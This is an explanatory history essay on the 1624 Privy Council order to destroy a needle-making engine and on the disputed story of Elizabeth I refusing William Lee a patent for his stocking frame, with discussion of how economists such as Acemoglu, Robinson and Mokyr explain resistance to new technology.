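# The 1623 Privy Council order to destroy a needle-making machine

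## What the Privy Council ordered in January 1624

On 20 January 1624 the English Privy Council ordered the suppression of an "engine", then the usual word for a machine, that made needles. Any such engine in the dominions of James I was to be seized and defaced, meaning broken or spoiled past use. The councillors acted after London's hand needlemakers complained, and they gave three reasons: the machine injured people, it deprived poor craftsmen of their living, and its operators cheated buyers by using bad material. Historians and economists now tell this story alongside that of William Lee's stocking frame, a knitting machine for which, as the story goes, Elizabeth I refused a patent. Both stories bear on a wider argument about rulers who block new technology, best known from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*.

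### The Council and the needle trade

The Privy Council was the monarch's body of advisers and chief officers, and it could issue orders with executive force without going to Parliament. It had 25 members in 1623, not all of whom needed to attend. Edwards's *The drapers of Shrewsbury and Oswestry seek to protect their trading privileges* explains that much of its work was routine, including sifting petitions to the Crown. The drapers' case gives a fair idea of how the Council handled trade disputes, and shows that it could bind a whole trade by order and withdraw the order when it wished. In 1613 the drapers, who dealt in cloth, complained that London merchants were secretly buying Welsh cloth. The Council asked local magistrates to investigate, followed their advice and barred the Londoners. It confirmed that ruling several times, most recently in February 1620, but in June 1621 it withdrew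 all its restraints on the sale of Welsh cloth because Parliament had moved towards free trade.

Needle-making was a small trade in England. Until the mid-sixteenth century, English smiths made needles from iron wire, and the better steel needles came from abroad. Religious refugees then brought the steel craft to England. Joyce Donald counts fifteen known needlemakers among them in *The Crendon Needlemakers*, a history of the trade in the Buckinghamshire village of Long Crendon. One of these needlemakers, Elias Creuse, applied to join the Blacksmiths' Company of London, was refused, and moved across the Thames to Southwark to escape its jurisdiction.

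Donald also describes how Long Crendon's makers still did the work around 1800. The maker cut steel wire to the length of a needle, fanned a handful of the pieces out on an anvil and hammered one end of each flat. He punched the eye halfway through the flattened end, then finished it with a second punch on a block of lead. He filed a groove on each side of the eye to take the thread, and shaped the head and the point with a file. Next he heated the needles red hot over charcoal, dropped them into cold water to harden them, and hammered straight the ones that had warped. He scoured them by rolling them in coarse cloth with sand and soft soap, then washed them and dried them in bran. Last, he ground the points on an emery wheel, 50 to 100 needles at a time, and the dust ruined his lungs. The work needed little capital, but each needle took many strokes, and a device that saved even one step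 could undercut the people who made their living this way.

The councillors wrote that the engine had done its harm "in these late times of scarcity". Their description fits other accounts of the period. Edwards writes that a severe depression in the wool industry, the country's largest, began in 1618, and that by 1622 prices were at their lowest for many years. *Relations of the Crown to Trade under James I* quotes Sir Ralph Maddison, who asked in July 1623 when anyone had seen "a land soe distressed without wars".

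### From petition to order

The affair began with a petition from the needlemakers. The City of London kept copies of its correspondence with the government in a letter-book, the Remembrancia, and *Companies*, a chapter of Overall and Overall's 1878 index to it, summarises the exchange. The Council forwarded the petition to the Lord Mayor and Aldermen on 29 November, asking whether the complaint was true and whether the remedy should be to suppress the engine altogether or something else. The printed index dates this letter 1629, evidently a slip for 1623, since the City's reply falls in December 1623. On 30 December two aldermen, Sir Thomas Middleton and John Gore, reported on the petition to the Court of Aldermen, which told the City's secretary to draft an answer.

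In that answer the aldermen said they had called in the Haberdashers and Tailors, trades that dealt in needles or worked with them. They had found that the engine was dangerous, that it deprived many people of their living, and that its operators defrauded buyers by using bad material. They had also sent for the operators, who were "aliens, not freemen", lived outside the City, and had refused to come. The aldermen advised the Council to suppress the engine throughout the kingdom, hold prices at the level of the last twenty years, and let the needlemakers of London inspect the quality of all needles.

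In Overall and Overall's summary of the petition, the needlemakers complain of bad metal and danger to the workmen, but not of lost livelihoods. The argument about poor people's living first appears in the aldermen's reply. The summary was made 250 years later and may have left something out, so the omission is weak evidence about the petition itself. But it fits the rest of the file, in which the quality of the needles gets at least as much attention as the jobs of the people who made them.

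### The terms

The Privy Council's order survives as a broadside, a single printed sheet titled *A Publication, or a Declaration of the Lords of the Counsels Order*. The Society of Antiquaries holds the original, according to the Oxford Text Archive's record. The list of those present at Whitehall, at the top of the sheet, gives the names or titles of eleven councillors, including the Lord Keeper, the Earl Marshal and Secretary Calvert, but does not include the king.

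The councillors first recited what the Lord Mayor and Aldermen had certified. Somebody had recently set up an engine for making needles, which had proved very dangerous to work with and had maimed the king's subjects. It had also "deprived great numbers of poor people of their means and livelihood", and "lastly", its operators used "much bad stuff", to the loss of everyone who bought the needles. The councillors did not rank these three complaints except by listing them in this order.

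They then turned to the operators, who had either withdrawn "into unknown places" or refused to answer. The printed text omits the aldermen's explanation that these people were foreigners who lived outside the City and were not members of it, so what may have been a dispute about jurisdiction reads as plain evasion. It is also unclear who the maimed subjects of the king were if the workmen were aliens. Perhaps the foreigners had hired English workers, but no source settles the question.

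The Privy Council ordered that the engine and its "deceitful Needles" be utterly suppressed in London and all the king's dominions, and "seized and defaced" whoever held them, "if no cause be showed to the contrary by Wednesday next", the 28th of January. The order was provisional, in a form lawyers would recognise. The ban would take effect automatically unless someone gave a good reason against it within eight days. In theory, the people it threatened could still defend their machine, but the only people with a reason to speak up had already gone into hiding.

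The Council also ordered that needles be made of steel, be as good as before, and cost no more than they had over the previous twenty years. The price cap seems meant to protect buyers, since the hand-makers could have raised prices once their competitor was gone. The Council had done something similar for Welsh cloth in 1620. Edwards recounts that it upheld the drapers' privilege and, in the same ruling, warned them against manipulating prices. The demand for steel suggests that the "bad stuff" was iron wire.

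Anyone who kept using the engine or the base material was to be brought before the nearest justice of the peace and punished as the contempt deserved. The councillors set no fine or prison term and named no officer to look for engines. They also did not adopt the aldermen's proposal that the London needlemakers should inspect the trade. Donald writes that the Council gave local justices powers of search. This goes a little further than the printed text, which provides only for apprehending offenders and bringing them in.

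The councillors did not describe the mechanism, name an inventor or say how many engines existed. Donald thinks it was probably an imported grindstone for pointing needles. A grindstone would explain the injuries, and foreigners could well have brought one over. But the needlemakers claimed that the engine was "first devised for the working of such deceitful ware", which sounds more like a device for making whole needles from cheap wire. Donald also says that Long Crendon's makers pointed their needles on a wheel, with methods that had not changed in two hundred years. Her guess would therefore have the awkward consequence that the trade took up the forbidden technique almost at once.

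The livelihood clause shows that the Council thought unemployment a respectable reason for suppressing a machine, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people the machine had put out of work. Petitioners of the period routinely spoke for the poor. The Shrewsbury drapers invoked many thousands of poor people in Wales, a concern that Edwards calls "almost certainly cosmetic". Late in the sixteenth century, the pinmakers and needlemakers told Elizabeth I that a ban on imported pins and needles would set thousands of the poor to work. The aldermen did hear witnesses in 1623, which gives the clause some support, but the witnesses came from the established trades, and nobody said how many people had lost their living.

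### Why "1623" means 1624

The broadside is dated 20 January 1623. In England the year then began on 25 March, so January, February and most of March still belonged to the old year. Historians call such a date Old Style, and editors often give both years, as in the "13 February 1623 [1624]" of *The convocation of 1624-5* (2024).

The order contains its own proof, because the councillors wrote that 28 January would be a Wednesday. The House of Commons headed its journal for 23 April 1624 "Veneris", Latin for Friday, as the transcript in British History Online's *23rd April 1624* shows. From 28 January to 23 April 1624 there are 3 days left in January, 29 in February (1624 was a leap year), 31 in March and 23 in April:

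3 + 29 + 31 + 23 = 86 = (12 × 7) + 2

Twelve full weeks do not change the weekday, so 28 January fell two weekdays before Friday, on a Wednesday. A year earlier is 52 weeks and a day earlier, so the same date in 1623 was a Tuesday, and only 1624 fits. The City's papers also support 1624, since the aldermen were still drafting their answer on 30 December 1623 and the Council cannot have acted on it eleven months earlier.

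(England also still used the Julian calendar, which ran ten days behind the Gregorian one. By today's calendar the order falls on 30 January 1624. The count above is unaffected, because all its dates are Julian.)

### Whether anybody carried it out

None of these sources records anyone destroying a needle-making engine. The City's letter-book, as Overall and Overall index it, has nothing on the matter after a second copy of the aldermen's answer. A hearing on 28 January or a later confirmation would have belonged in the Council's own register, which British History Online's *Acts of the Privy Council of England Volume 39, 1623-1625* (1933) reproduces. Donald, who cites page 167 of the register for the order, reports that the Council prohibited the engine but mentions no hearing or seizure.

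This lack of records is weak evidence either way. The ban needed no confirmation if nobody came to oppose it, and a country justice who broke up a machine had little reason to report it to Whitehall. The file does show that the operators had already ignored one summons, lived beyond the City's reach, and could move. Donald speculates that the engine ended up in a barn in Long Crendon. She neither has nor claims to have evidence for this, but the order would not have made such a move difficult.

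The broadside is the only sign that anyone tried to publicize the ban. Cataloguers suggest that W. Jones of London printed it. Royal proclamations normally came from the king's printers, so the needlemakers may have paid for this one and handed it round themselves. This is a guess, but it would at least explain why the title describes the order as one "for the Needle-makers".

### The trade after 1624

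The needlemakers kept making requests after the order, which suggests that it had not given them what they wanted. They had no guild of their own, but belonged to the Blacksmiths, the Drapers, the Merchant Taylors and other companies, and were a minority in each. According to Redditch Heritage's *The Long Crendon Connection*, they could not control the quality of needles, the number of apprentices or the flow of imports, and attempts to regulate the trade through the Blacksmiths failed. In the 1650s John Hobcroft and his fellow makers petitioned for a company. Oliver Cromwell granted the charter on 10 November 1656, and after the Restoration Charles II granted a new one on 9 February 1664. The Needlemakers' Company says the first charter aimed for good quality and fewer foreign needles, which is close to the complaint of 1623 but doesn't include the engine. The 1664 charter finally gave the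 company's leaders the right of search that the aldermen had recommended forty years earlier. Donald adds that the rules barred women other than masters' widows from the work and allowed each master one apprentice.

Five years later, iron needles were still being sold despite the rule that needles must be made of steel. Charles II banned all needle imports in *A Proclamation Prohibiting the Importation of Foreign Needles*, dated 5 April 1669, after the company complained that dealers were repacking foreign needles "deceitfully made of Iron-Wire" and selling them as English. The company's members had to use steel, which alone cost them more than the finished imports sold for. This time the Crown named who was to seize and destroy the goods, including customs officers and the company's own wardens. The proclamation does not mention an engine. The order of 1624 may have got rid of it, but it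 is just as possible that the machine had failed by itself or had never been used in more than one workshop.

Donald's history suggests that needle-making stayed a hand trade for so long for reasons other than the Council's order. The tightest restrictions after 1664 came from the London company, and makers got round them by leaving London. John Warwick of Long Crendon served his apprenticeship in London, became free of the company in 1681 and went home, where the company could not easily interfere with his work. Makers adopted machinery where power was cheap. Early in the nineteenth century, those in Redditch, Worcestershire, were stamping out the eyes with a mechanical punch and scouring needles in water mills. A machine that cut the wire and ground the points was patented in 1833, according to an 1888 encyclopaedia reproduced in *Needle Makers* on the hobby site Fiddlebase. Long Crendon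 had little capital and almost no water power, and its coal had to come by wagon from Oxford. A steam-driven factory opened there after 1848 and closed in 1862, and its owners took two-thirds of the workers with them to Redditch.

None of these accounts mentions a nineteenth-century manufacturer being hindered by the 1624 order or asking for it to be lifted. The Council may have put one group of foreign craftsmen out of business and discouraged others from trying, and a delay of some years cannot be ruled out. But a single order that no officer had a duty to enforce does not fully explain two centuries of hand work. The needlemakers' company did not survive the change from hand work in any useful form. In the City of London Livery Companies Commission's *Evidences, 1883*, its representatives agreed that it had been close to dissolving before new members, who wanted to belong to a City company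 at moderate cost, revived it. They had offered prizes to encourage the craft at Redditch, but gave up because the manufacturers there were too jealous of one another.

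## William Lee's stocking frame and the patent he did not get

The stocking frame appeared a generation before the needle engine and threatened a larger trade. Hand knitting needed almost no equipment and gave women, children and old people a second income in winter, when farm work was short, as Knitting Together's *The Foundation of the Knitting Industry* explains. According to tradition, William Lee of Calverton in Nottinghamshire built a machine in 1589 that did the same work. As far as anyone can tell, he failed to get an English patent, a royal grant of the sole right to make or sell something. Economists now repeat the story that Elizabeth I refused him one because she feared for the hand knitters, but there is very little evidence that this was her reason.

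### How the frame works

A hand knitter makes one loop at a time, while the stocking frame has a separate needle for every loop in the row and makes the whole row at once. Each needle ends in a long, springy hook called a beard. Pressing the beard pushes its tip into a hollow in the needle's stem and closes the hook.

At the start of a cycle, the last row of knitting hangs from the needles. The knitter lays yarn across them, and thin plates called sinkers drop between the needles and push the yarn down into a row of loops. The sinkers then draw these new loops forward into the open hooks, and a presser bar comes down and closes each hook over its loop. The old loops slide over the closed hooks and off the ends of the needles, and each is left hanging from the new loop inside it. The presser bar lifts, the sinkers pull the fabric out of the way, and the knitter lays the next length of yarn.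 The frame makes a flat, shaped piece, which is then sewn into a stocking. Blackner's *Framework-Knitting Branch*, part of an 1815 history of Nottingham, puts the speed at six times that of hand knitting, though this may describe a later and better machine than Lee's first.

The number of needles per inch determines how fine the fabric is. Lee's first frame had eight, which suited worsted, a smooth woollen yarn. The next had 16 and could knit silk, though some accounts say Lee reached 20. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024) cites an examination of eight stockings from burials between 1576 and 1652, which have 15 to 25 stitches to the inch. The first frame's work would have been coarser than any of these, and the 16-needle frame's would only just have matched the coarsest.

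Nobody knows what the first frame looked like, because the earliest drawings date from 1656. In the 1950s Eric Pasold, a hosiery manufacturer, worked backwards from those drawings, removed everything that knitting did not require, and built a working model. He used tools that Lee could have had, such as a file, a hammer and a drill. His model shows that a date of 1589 is possible but does not confirm it.

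### The queen's speech

*Why Nations Fail*, a Merchants and Mechanics essay on Acemoglu and Robinson's book, quotes their telling of the familiar version. In their account, Lee takes his machine to London in 1589, rents a building and finds a patron in Lord Hunsdon, a privy councillor. The queen comes to see the frame and refuses the patent. "Consider thou what the invention could do to my poor subjects," she tells him, saying it would take away their work and make them beggars. Lee tries France without success, then comes home and asks James I, who refuses on the same grounds.

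A post on the economics blog Conversable Economist tried to trace the speech to its source. Acemoglu and Robinson cite a website about Calverton village, which presents Lee's life story as if he were telling it himself. The World Bank, which used the speech in its *World Development Report* for 2019, cites a history of Leicester, but the blog's author could not find the speech there. The earliest source the post found was a history of the framework knitters published in 1831 by Gravenor Henson, a trade union leader.

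Henson words the queen's answer quite differently. She tells Hunsdon, not Lee, that she has "too much love to my poor people" to spend money on an invention that would ruin them. She adds, in a passage the modern version leaves out, that she might have granted a patent for a machine that made silk stockings, since it would have affected few of her subjects, but that the sole right to make stockings for everybody was too important to give to one man. Taken literally, that right would have been a monopoly on stockings made by any method, and it could have hurt hand knitters more than the machine itself. Henson also writes that the queen was deeply disappointed to find Lee making woollen stockings instead of silk, so even in his account jobs are only one of her objections. He is more careful than many who have repeated the story, since he offers the speech only as the gist of what she "is said"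 to have answered.

Henson's informants were old stocking makers. He names a Mr Hardy of London and a Mr Woods of Godalming, and also mentions a 92-year-old in a Nottingham almshouse. Hardy began his apprenticeship in 1711, 122 years after the supposed audience. The historian Harte points out in *William Lee's Knitting Invention* that Henson was only five when Hardy died in 1790. Henson also wanted the government to regulate the trade and protect knitters' living standards, and a story about a queen who put her poor subjects first suited his case. That doesn't mean he invented it, but he had little reason to doubt what the old men told him.

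Joan Thirsk, a historian of the rural economy, made the central criticism in *The Rural Economy of England* (1984). She called the story a tradition among old stocking knitters and wrote that it "is not supported by any documentary evidence". She concluded that historians could therefore suspect "a garbled version of the truth", which leaves open the possibility that Lee did meet some rebuff. *Merchants and Mechanics*, which quotes her, treats it as commonly accepted that the queen urged Lee to adapt his frame to silk. But the queen's disappointment over the wool also seems to appear first in Henson, so that part of the story may rest on the same knitters' tradition.

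Earlier writers give much less detail. Edmund Howes, a chronicler of Lee's own day, wrote in 1618 that Lee took his art to France "because he was not regarded in England". The queen first appears in 1677, in Thoroton's *Calverton, and Salterford*. In his account, which he had from a gentleman named John Story, Lee or his brother James works the frame in front of her, and no refusal is mentioned. Blackner says she treated Lee with neglect, "if not with contempt", and suggests that she was too busy with her triumph over the Armada or with her admirers. None of these writers mentions the hand knitters' jobs, which first appear in Henson. Five years after Henson, *Andrew Ure on the Early History of the Hosiery Industry, 1836* attributed the fear for poor people's work to James I, and explained Elizabeth's failure to help by her declining years. Because this motive first appears more than two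 centuries late, and Henson and Ure give it to different monarchs, it looks like an explanation that people added to a failure they already knew about.

### What Lee's own papers show

Harte counts only six references to Lee from Lee's lifetime, including Howes's. None of them, as Harte quotes them, mentions Elizabeth or an application for an English patent, so both the request and the refusal are undocumented.

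On 6 June 1600 Lee signed a partnership with George Brooke, a well-connected investor. Brooke was to put in about £500, and the two would share the profits for 22 years after the first £200 had gone to Lee. Their agreement refers to the "secret of the said invention", and secrecy was the obvious protection for an inventor without a patent. The partnership did not last, because Brooke was arrested for treason in 1603 and executed.

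In 1605 Lee petitioned London's Court of Aldermen, the body that later advised the Privy Council to suppress the needle engine. He asked for the freedom of the City and for rooms to work in. The aldermen sent his petition to a committee, and it does not appear in their minutes again. In March 1609 the Weavers' Company admitted him as a "foreign brother", a membership class for outsiders, and described him in its records as a "weaver of silk stockings by engine". He was evidently short of money and backers, but a London company knew about his machine and accepted his fee.

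Parry, in *William Lee and the Stocking Knitting Frame*, accepts that both monarchs turned Lee down and gives good reasons why they might have. Members of Parliament were complaining about monopolies, bad harvests had caused unrest, and England was at war with Spain. The Privy Council used the livelihood argument against the needle engine two decades after Elizabeth's death, so she could well have made a similar argument herself, but Parry cites no document in which she did.

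### To Rouen and back

*Merchants and Mechanics* dates Lee's success with silk to 1599, Parry to 1598, and Henson to 1596 or 1597. The date of his move to France is even less certain. Science Museum Group's *William Lee* gives 1603, while *Merchants and Mechanics* dates a contract he signed for Rouen to 1608. Harte places the move between Lee's admission to the Weavers in 1609 and 16 February 1612, when Lee, by then living in Rouen, signed a contract with a citizen named Pierre de Caux. Lee had already delivered four frames. He agreed to supply four more and six English workmen, and to teach French apprentices to use the machines and local ironworkers to build them.

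This contract damages Henson's credibility. In his account, Lee died of a broken heart in Paris in 1610, soon after the assassination of his protector, Henry IV. But Lee signed the contract nearly two years later, and another Rouen document shows him still in the stocking business on 1 March 1615. If the old knitters were wrong about how and when he died, they could easily be wrong about a conversation twenty years earlier. *Why Nations Fail* says Lee returned from France to petition James I, but none of the six references supports this, and Henson puts James's refusal before the move to France. Henson also says only that James refused Lee "remuneration", without giving the hand knitters as the reason.

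After Lee's death his brother James returned to England with seven workmen and their frames. The number seven dates back at least to a 1657 petition from framework knitters to Oliver Cromwell, which Costume Historian quotes. Knitting Together's *fashionable stockings* counts eight frames and says that James sold them in London before going on to Nottinghamshire. Lee's former apprentice Aston, who had worked as a miller, had been improving the machine there. He is said to have doubled the number of stitches per inch by adding fixed sinkers between the moving ones. England now had two centres of frame knitting, with London making mostly silk stockings and Nottinghamshire mostly worsted ones.

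### How far the frame spread

*Merchants and Mechanics* gives 400 to 500 frames in London and about 150 in Nottinghamshire by 1644. *Knitting Together* gives almost the same numbers for 1664, with the 150 split between Nottingham and Leicester. One of the dates is probably a copying error, and 1664 seems more likely to be right. Blackner reports only two frames in the town of Nottingham in 1641, and a total of about 600 in 1664 is consistent with the 700 that *Costume Historian* gives for 1669.

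| Year | Frames | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1644 or 1664 | 400–500 | London | Merchants and Mechanics (1644); Knitting Together (1664) |
| 1644 or 1664 | about 150 | Nottinghamshire, or Nottingham and Leicester | the same |
| 1669 | 700 | England | Costume Historian |
| 1700 | 1,400 | London | Merchants and Mechanics |
| 1714 | 8,000–9,000 | England | Costume Historian |
| 1727 | 8,000 | Great Britain | Knitting Together |
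| 1750 | 14,000 | England | Merchants and Mechanics |

Between 1664 and the middle of the eighteenth century, the number of frames doubled roughly every twenty years. Growth had been slow before that for practical reasons. Even in the 1660s a frame cost £20 to £30, more than a worker earned in a year, and its fine mechanism could only be worked in daylight. It was profitable mainly for expensive silk and fine worsted goods, so hand knitters kept the cheaper end of the market. According to Knitting Together, both branches grew for two centuries after Lee, so the ruin that the queen supposedly foresaw did not come in that time. Harte adds that women in the Midlands knitted for very little, so a machine saved less there than in London, where wages were rising. A patent might still have brought Lee investors sooner and kept him in England.

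### Refusing a patent and forbidding a machine

A patent would have let Lee stop other people from copying his design. Without one, he could still build frames, sell stockings and take on partners, but so could anyone else who learned how the machine worked. Patents were a royal favour, and inventors had no right to one. "Merchants and Mechanics" mentions that Harington's water closet did not get one either. Monopolies were also deeply unpopular. In 1601 the Commons considered a bill to abolish them, and Elizabeth promised to cancel the worst. A monarch could therefore refuse a patent out of dislike for monopolies, even without objecting to the machine.

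The Privy Council's order of 1624 outlawed the needle engine itself, but Harte found no such order against the stocking frame. Lee struggled because nobody in power would help him.

Later governments went further and protected the frame. Cromwell granted the London framework knitters a charter in 1657, and Charles II granted another in 1663 that extended their company's authority to all of England and Wales. Blackner describes an act from the 1690s that banned sending frames abroad, with a penalty of £40 and the loss of the frame. The ban came late, since *The Age of Machinery* (2019) describes a small but significant export trade in the machines during the seventeenth century. In 1788 Parliament made it a felony to break a stocking frame, and in 1812, after a wave of frame-breaking, it briefly made the offence punishable by death.

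## How historians and economists have used the two stories

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson open the seventh chapter of *Why Nations Fail* (2012) with William Lee and his stocking frame. They use his failure to get a patent to argue that living standards hardly rose for thousands of years because rulers blocked innovation, less from pity for displaced workers than from fear for their own power. The chapter does not mention the needle order. The Privy Council actually suppressed that machine and put its reasons in writing, which seems to make the order better evidence for the theory than Lee's story, but those reasons are not the ones the theory predicts.

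### Creative destruction and political losers

New techniques make a society richer, but they also ruin firms, skills and livelihoods that depended on the old ones. Economists call this creative destruction. Acemoglu and Robinson call the people who lose income from it "economic losers" and those who lose power "political losers". A hand knitter put out of work by a frame is an economic loser. A monarch becomes a political loser if the unemployed knitters riot, or if the owners of the frames grow rich enough to demand a share in government.

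The distinction matters because, in Acemoglu and Robinson's view, innovators can often get round resistance from workers, as they did with the Luddites, but not resistance from a ruler who controls the courts and the army. They argue that before the seventeenth century almost every society had "extractive" institutions, which let a narrow elite take wealth from everyone else. Such an elite had much to lose from change and the means to prevent it. They call the fear of creative destruction "the main reason why there was no sustained increase in living standards" between the beginnings of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

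As evidence that living standards stagnated, Acemoglu and Robinson cite the economic historian Robert Allen. He used the wages in a price edict that the emperor Diocletian issued in 301 to work out how well an unskilled Roman lived, and found almost exactly the standard of an unskilled worker in seventeenth-century Italy. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that nobody knows how well Diocletian enforced the edict. The comparison also shows only that growth had not lasted, not why.

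They support their claim about the cause with cases of varying quality, the best of which is printing in the Ottoman Empire. Sultan Bayezid II forbade Muslims to print in Arabic in 1485, and no sultan licensed a press until 1727. Even then, three religious scholars had to check the proofs, and the press and its successors had produced 24 books by 1797. By 1800 perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the sultan's subjects could read, compared with 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women in England. Books can spread sedition, so a sultan had an obvious political reason to fear them, regardless of how printing affected scribes.

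The case of Denis Papin is weaker. In 1705 he built a steamboat and set out down the river Fulda in Germany, where a guild of boatmen had a monopoly on traffic. The local ruler's councillors refused him free passage without giving reasons, and the boatmen then smashed the boat and its engine. The boatmen were economic losers defending their income, and the story doesn't show what the ruler feared.

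Lee's case has a similar gap. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Elizabeth I and James I turned him down because they feared that displaced knitters would cause instability and threaten the throne. But in the speech they quote, Elizabeth expresses pity for subjects who would lose their work and become beggars, and she does not mention disorder. Acemoglu and Robinson cite no document from either reign to show that the motive was fear.

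Acemoglu and Robinson's sourcing for Lee is also thin. Their chapter notes cite specialist historians on petitions to Parliament, the excise and the Bank of England, but only the Calverton village website on Lee. They write that Lee "recorded" watching his mother and sisters knit in the evening and "recalled" how the idea of the machine obsessed him. The website has Lee tell his own life story, so these seem to be the words of a modern narrator, not Lee's. Their theory doesn't depend on Lee, and they offer many other cases, but they introduce it with one of the least reliable.

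### Where the needle order comes in

Acemoglu and Robinson's seventh chapter doesn't mention the needle order. The only needles in it are the knitting needles used by Lee's mother and sisters, and the only event it dates to 1623 is the Statute of Monopolies, which stopped James I from creating new monopolies within England. (Parliament passed the statute in 1624 by the modern calendar, so its date is confusing in the same way as the needle order's.) The book's chapter-by-chapter notes don't list a source on the needle trade either. Their account of Lee is therefore the wrong source to cite for the order.

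The order reached modern readers by a different route, through Donald, who took it from the City of London's index and the Council's printed register. He told it as part of the history of one village's trade and did not mention the stocking frame. The two stories together are not a standard example among economic historians either. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, surveyed resistance to new techniques from sixteenth-century Parisian coppersmiths to the printers of Fleet Street, but used neither Lee nor the needle engine as an example.

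The needle order cannot confirm the conversation in Lee's story, which supposedly took place 35 years earlier, under a different monarch, and concerned a different machine. Someone might still combine the two stories because the order, which involves nobody famous, seems to provide the documentary evidence missing from Lee's story, with its famous queen and memorable speech.

### How losers get a machine banned

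Mokyr's explanation of resistance starts with the people who lose income, and it fits the needle affair well. He asks how a society decides whether to adopt a new technique, and distinguishes three ways of deciding. The market may decide, as firms adopt whatever is profitable. A designated body may decide, such as a court, a parliament, a dictator or even a mob. Or everyone may vote. He writes the actual decision rule, *G*, as a mixture:

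*G* = *aG*<sub>M</sub> + *βG*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *a* − *β*)*G*<sub>V</sub>

Here *G*<sub>M</sub> stands for the market, *G*<sub>D</sub> for the designated body and *G*<sub>V</sub> for the vote. The weights *a* and *β*, whose sum cannot exceed 1, can be read as the shares of cases that the market and the designated body decide. In a pure market economy *a* is 1. People who expect to lose under one rule have a reason to push for another, which is why much of the struggle over technology is about who gets to decide.

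The market serves the losers badly because they cannot vote against a machine there. A needlemaker could refuse to use the engine, but he could not stop other people from buying its needles. By petitioning the Council, the needlemakers moved the decision from the buyers to a body that might listen to them. In Mokyr's terms, *a* fell from 1 to 0 for this one machine, and *β* rose from 0 to 1.

Craftsmen had a stronger motive to resist new machines than owners of equipment did. Mokyr points out that mill owners put up little resistance to steam, although it made their riverside sites less valuable, because they could buy steam engines themselves. A craftsman cannot sell a skill that has become useless, and finds it harder to learn another as he gets older. If a machine creates more wealth than it destroys, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but they rarely do,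 because it is hard to identify the losers and measure their losses. The Council did not try to arrange compensation in either direction. It set no terms on which the engine could continue, and offered its operators nothing for losing it.

Mokyr's list of reasons for resistance includes the other two complaints in the order as well as lost jobs. Workers may oppose a machine that injures people even if the work pays well. Buyers distrust new products because they can't easily judge them, and fear that the seller will cheat them and disappear. The needlemakers had an interest in making both complaints, but either could have been true and might have persuaded the councillors even if nobody had lost a job.

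Mokyr's argument about guilds fits this case less well. He blames them for much of Europe's resistance to innovation, because they controlled prices, methods and entry to a trade. By fixing prices, they stopped an inventor from underselling his rivals. But the needlemakers had no guild of their own in 1624, and the Council set only a maximum price, so a cheaper producer could still undercut them. The Council's insistence on steel did more to limit methods. Historians also disagree about guilds in general. Mokyr mentions S. R. Epstein, who defends them for passing technical knowledge from one generation to the next.

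### What the silence about unrest can tell

The needlemakers complained first, and London's magistrates then investigated and backed them. In its order, the Privy Council mentioned poverty, injury and fraud, but not riots. This looks like a case of economic losers persuading a government to help them. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that the councillors helped because they feared what unemployed craftsmen might do.

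The order's silence about disorder does not rule it out as a motive. The councillors were repeating what the aldermen had certified, so the text gives the case against the engine, not their private discussion of it. A government worried about disorder also has a good reason not to say so on a printed sheet meant for the people it is worried about. Concern for employment and fear of disorder were also hard to separate at the time. Gendron (2021), in *Employment preservation and textile regulation in early modern England, 1550–1640*, quotes a description of the national government's "simple mandate: to keep the peace and defend the realm", and argues that unemployment threatened it. A councillor who wrote about poor people losing their living in a time of scarcity may have been thinking about public order without needing to mention it.

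However, the councillors could have written the same words out of pity, or to oblige the City of London, so the order gives almost no support to either reading. If a ruler's expressions of pity always conceal fear, no such expression can count against the theory, and its defenders need other evidence of the fear. Letters between councillors would help, as would evidence that the Crown protected trades likely to riot and ignored harmless ones.

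The limited indirect evidence weakly suggests that the Council was not acting out of fear of revolt. Needle-making was a small trade, with its members scattered among several London companies. The National Archives' *Record revealed* traces machine-breaking in England back to the second half of the seventeenth century, so the councillors of 1624 probably had no earlier wave of wrecked machines in mind. The Council could also cite security when that was its reason. In 1585, as Gendron recounts, it ordered that poor wool dealers in the northern counties be spared lawsuits so that they would be available to defend the Scottish border. The comparison is limited, though, because that order was an instruction to officials and the needle order was a public notice.

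### When concern for jobs loosened the rules

In the larger history behind those lawsuits, the Crown's concern for employment had the opposite effect from the one it had in the needle case. In 1552 Parliament banned middlemen from the wool trade, so that only the Merchants of the Staple and the clothmakers could buy from the growers. The Staplers, who held the monopoly on exporting raw wool, had asked for the ban because English clothmakers were using more and more of the wool.

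A rich clothier could cope with this because he could travel to the sheep country and buy in bulk. A poor clothier might have no horse, and growers did not want to sell in the small amounts he could afford. Without a dealer to bring him wool, he had to stop work, and so did the people who spun and wove for him. Gendron shows that the government understood this and made repeated exceptions. Parliament exempted Halifax in 1555, letting dealers there sell to poor clothiers but not to rich ones. Lincoln got a similar statute in 1589, and the Council halted prosecutions in Canterbury in the 1590s because the trade gave poor people work.

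A dispute from 1590 shows how the Council made decisions. Randall Tenche, a clothier from Leeds who claimed to speak for the whole north, asked the Council to enforce the ban strictly, and it agreed. Within months the Earl of Derby asked for an exemption for Lancashire and Cheshire. Two of his deputies, also local magistrates, described lawsuits against clothworkers in Rochdale and warned that enforcement would ruin thousands of poor people. The Council consulted the attorney general and gave way.

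James I tried to reverse course in 1615 by ordering full enforcement, whatever exemptions people held. Private informers, who earned a share of the penalties, brought most of the prosecutions, and in 1616 cases in the Court of Exchequer rose by as much as 1,200 per cent. The Council then limited the ban to the four months after shearing, and licensed dealers to supply the makers of lighter cloth. From 1617 to 1620 it gave the Staplers a monopoly of the wool trade. Parliament repealed the act of 1552 in 1624, the same year the Council suppressed the needle engine.

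In each of these decisions, the Council protected the arrangement that seemed to employ more people. Wool dealers kept poor clothiers in business, while the engine was said to put poor needlemakers out of work. The Council therefore did not consistently oppose innovation or defend privilege. The needle order also gave informers no financial incentive, because it set no fine from which they could collect a share.

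Gendron's evidence needs some care, because petitioners knew which argument worked on the Council. When the Staplers sought their monopoly, they told the councillors that wool merchants kept "many millions" of the poor at work, though the country had only about five million people. We can learn from such a claim what the Council wanted to hear, but not how many jobs were at stake. The Council's decisions are better evidence, because it repeatedly gave up rules that it otherwise approved of and that powerful merchants supported.

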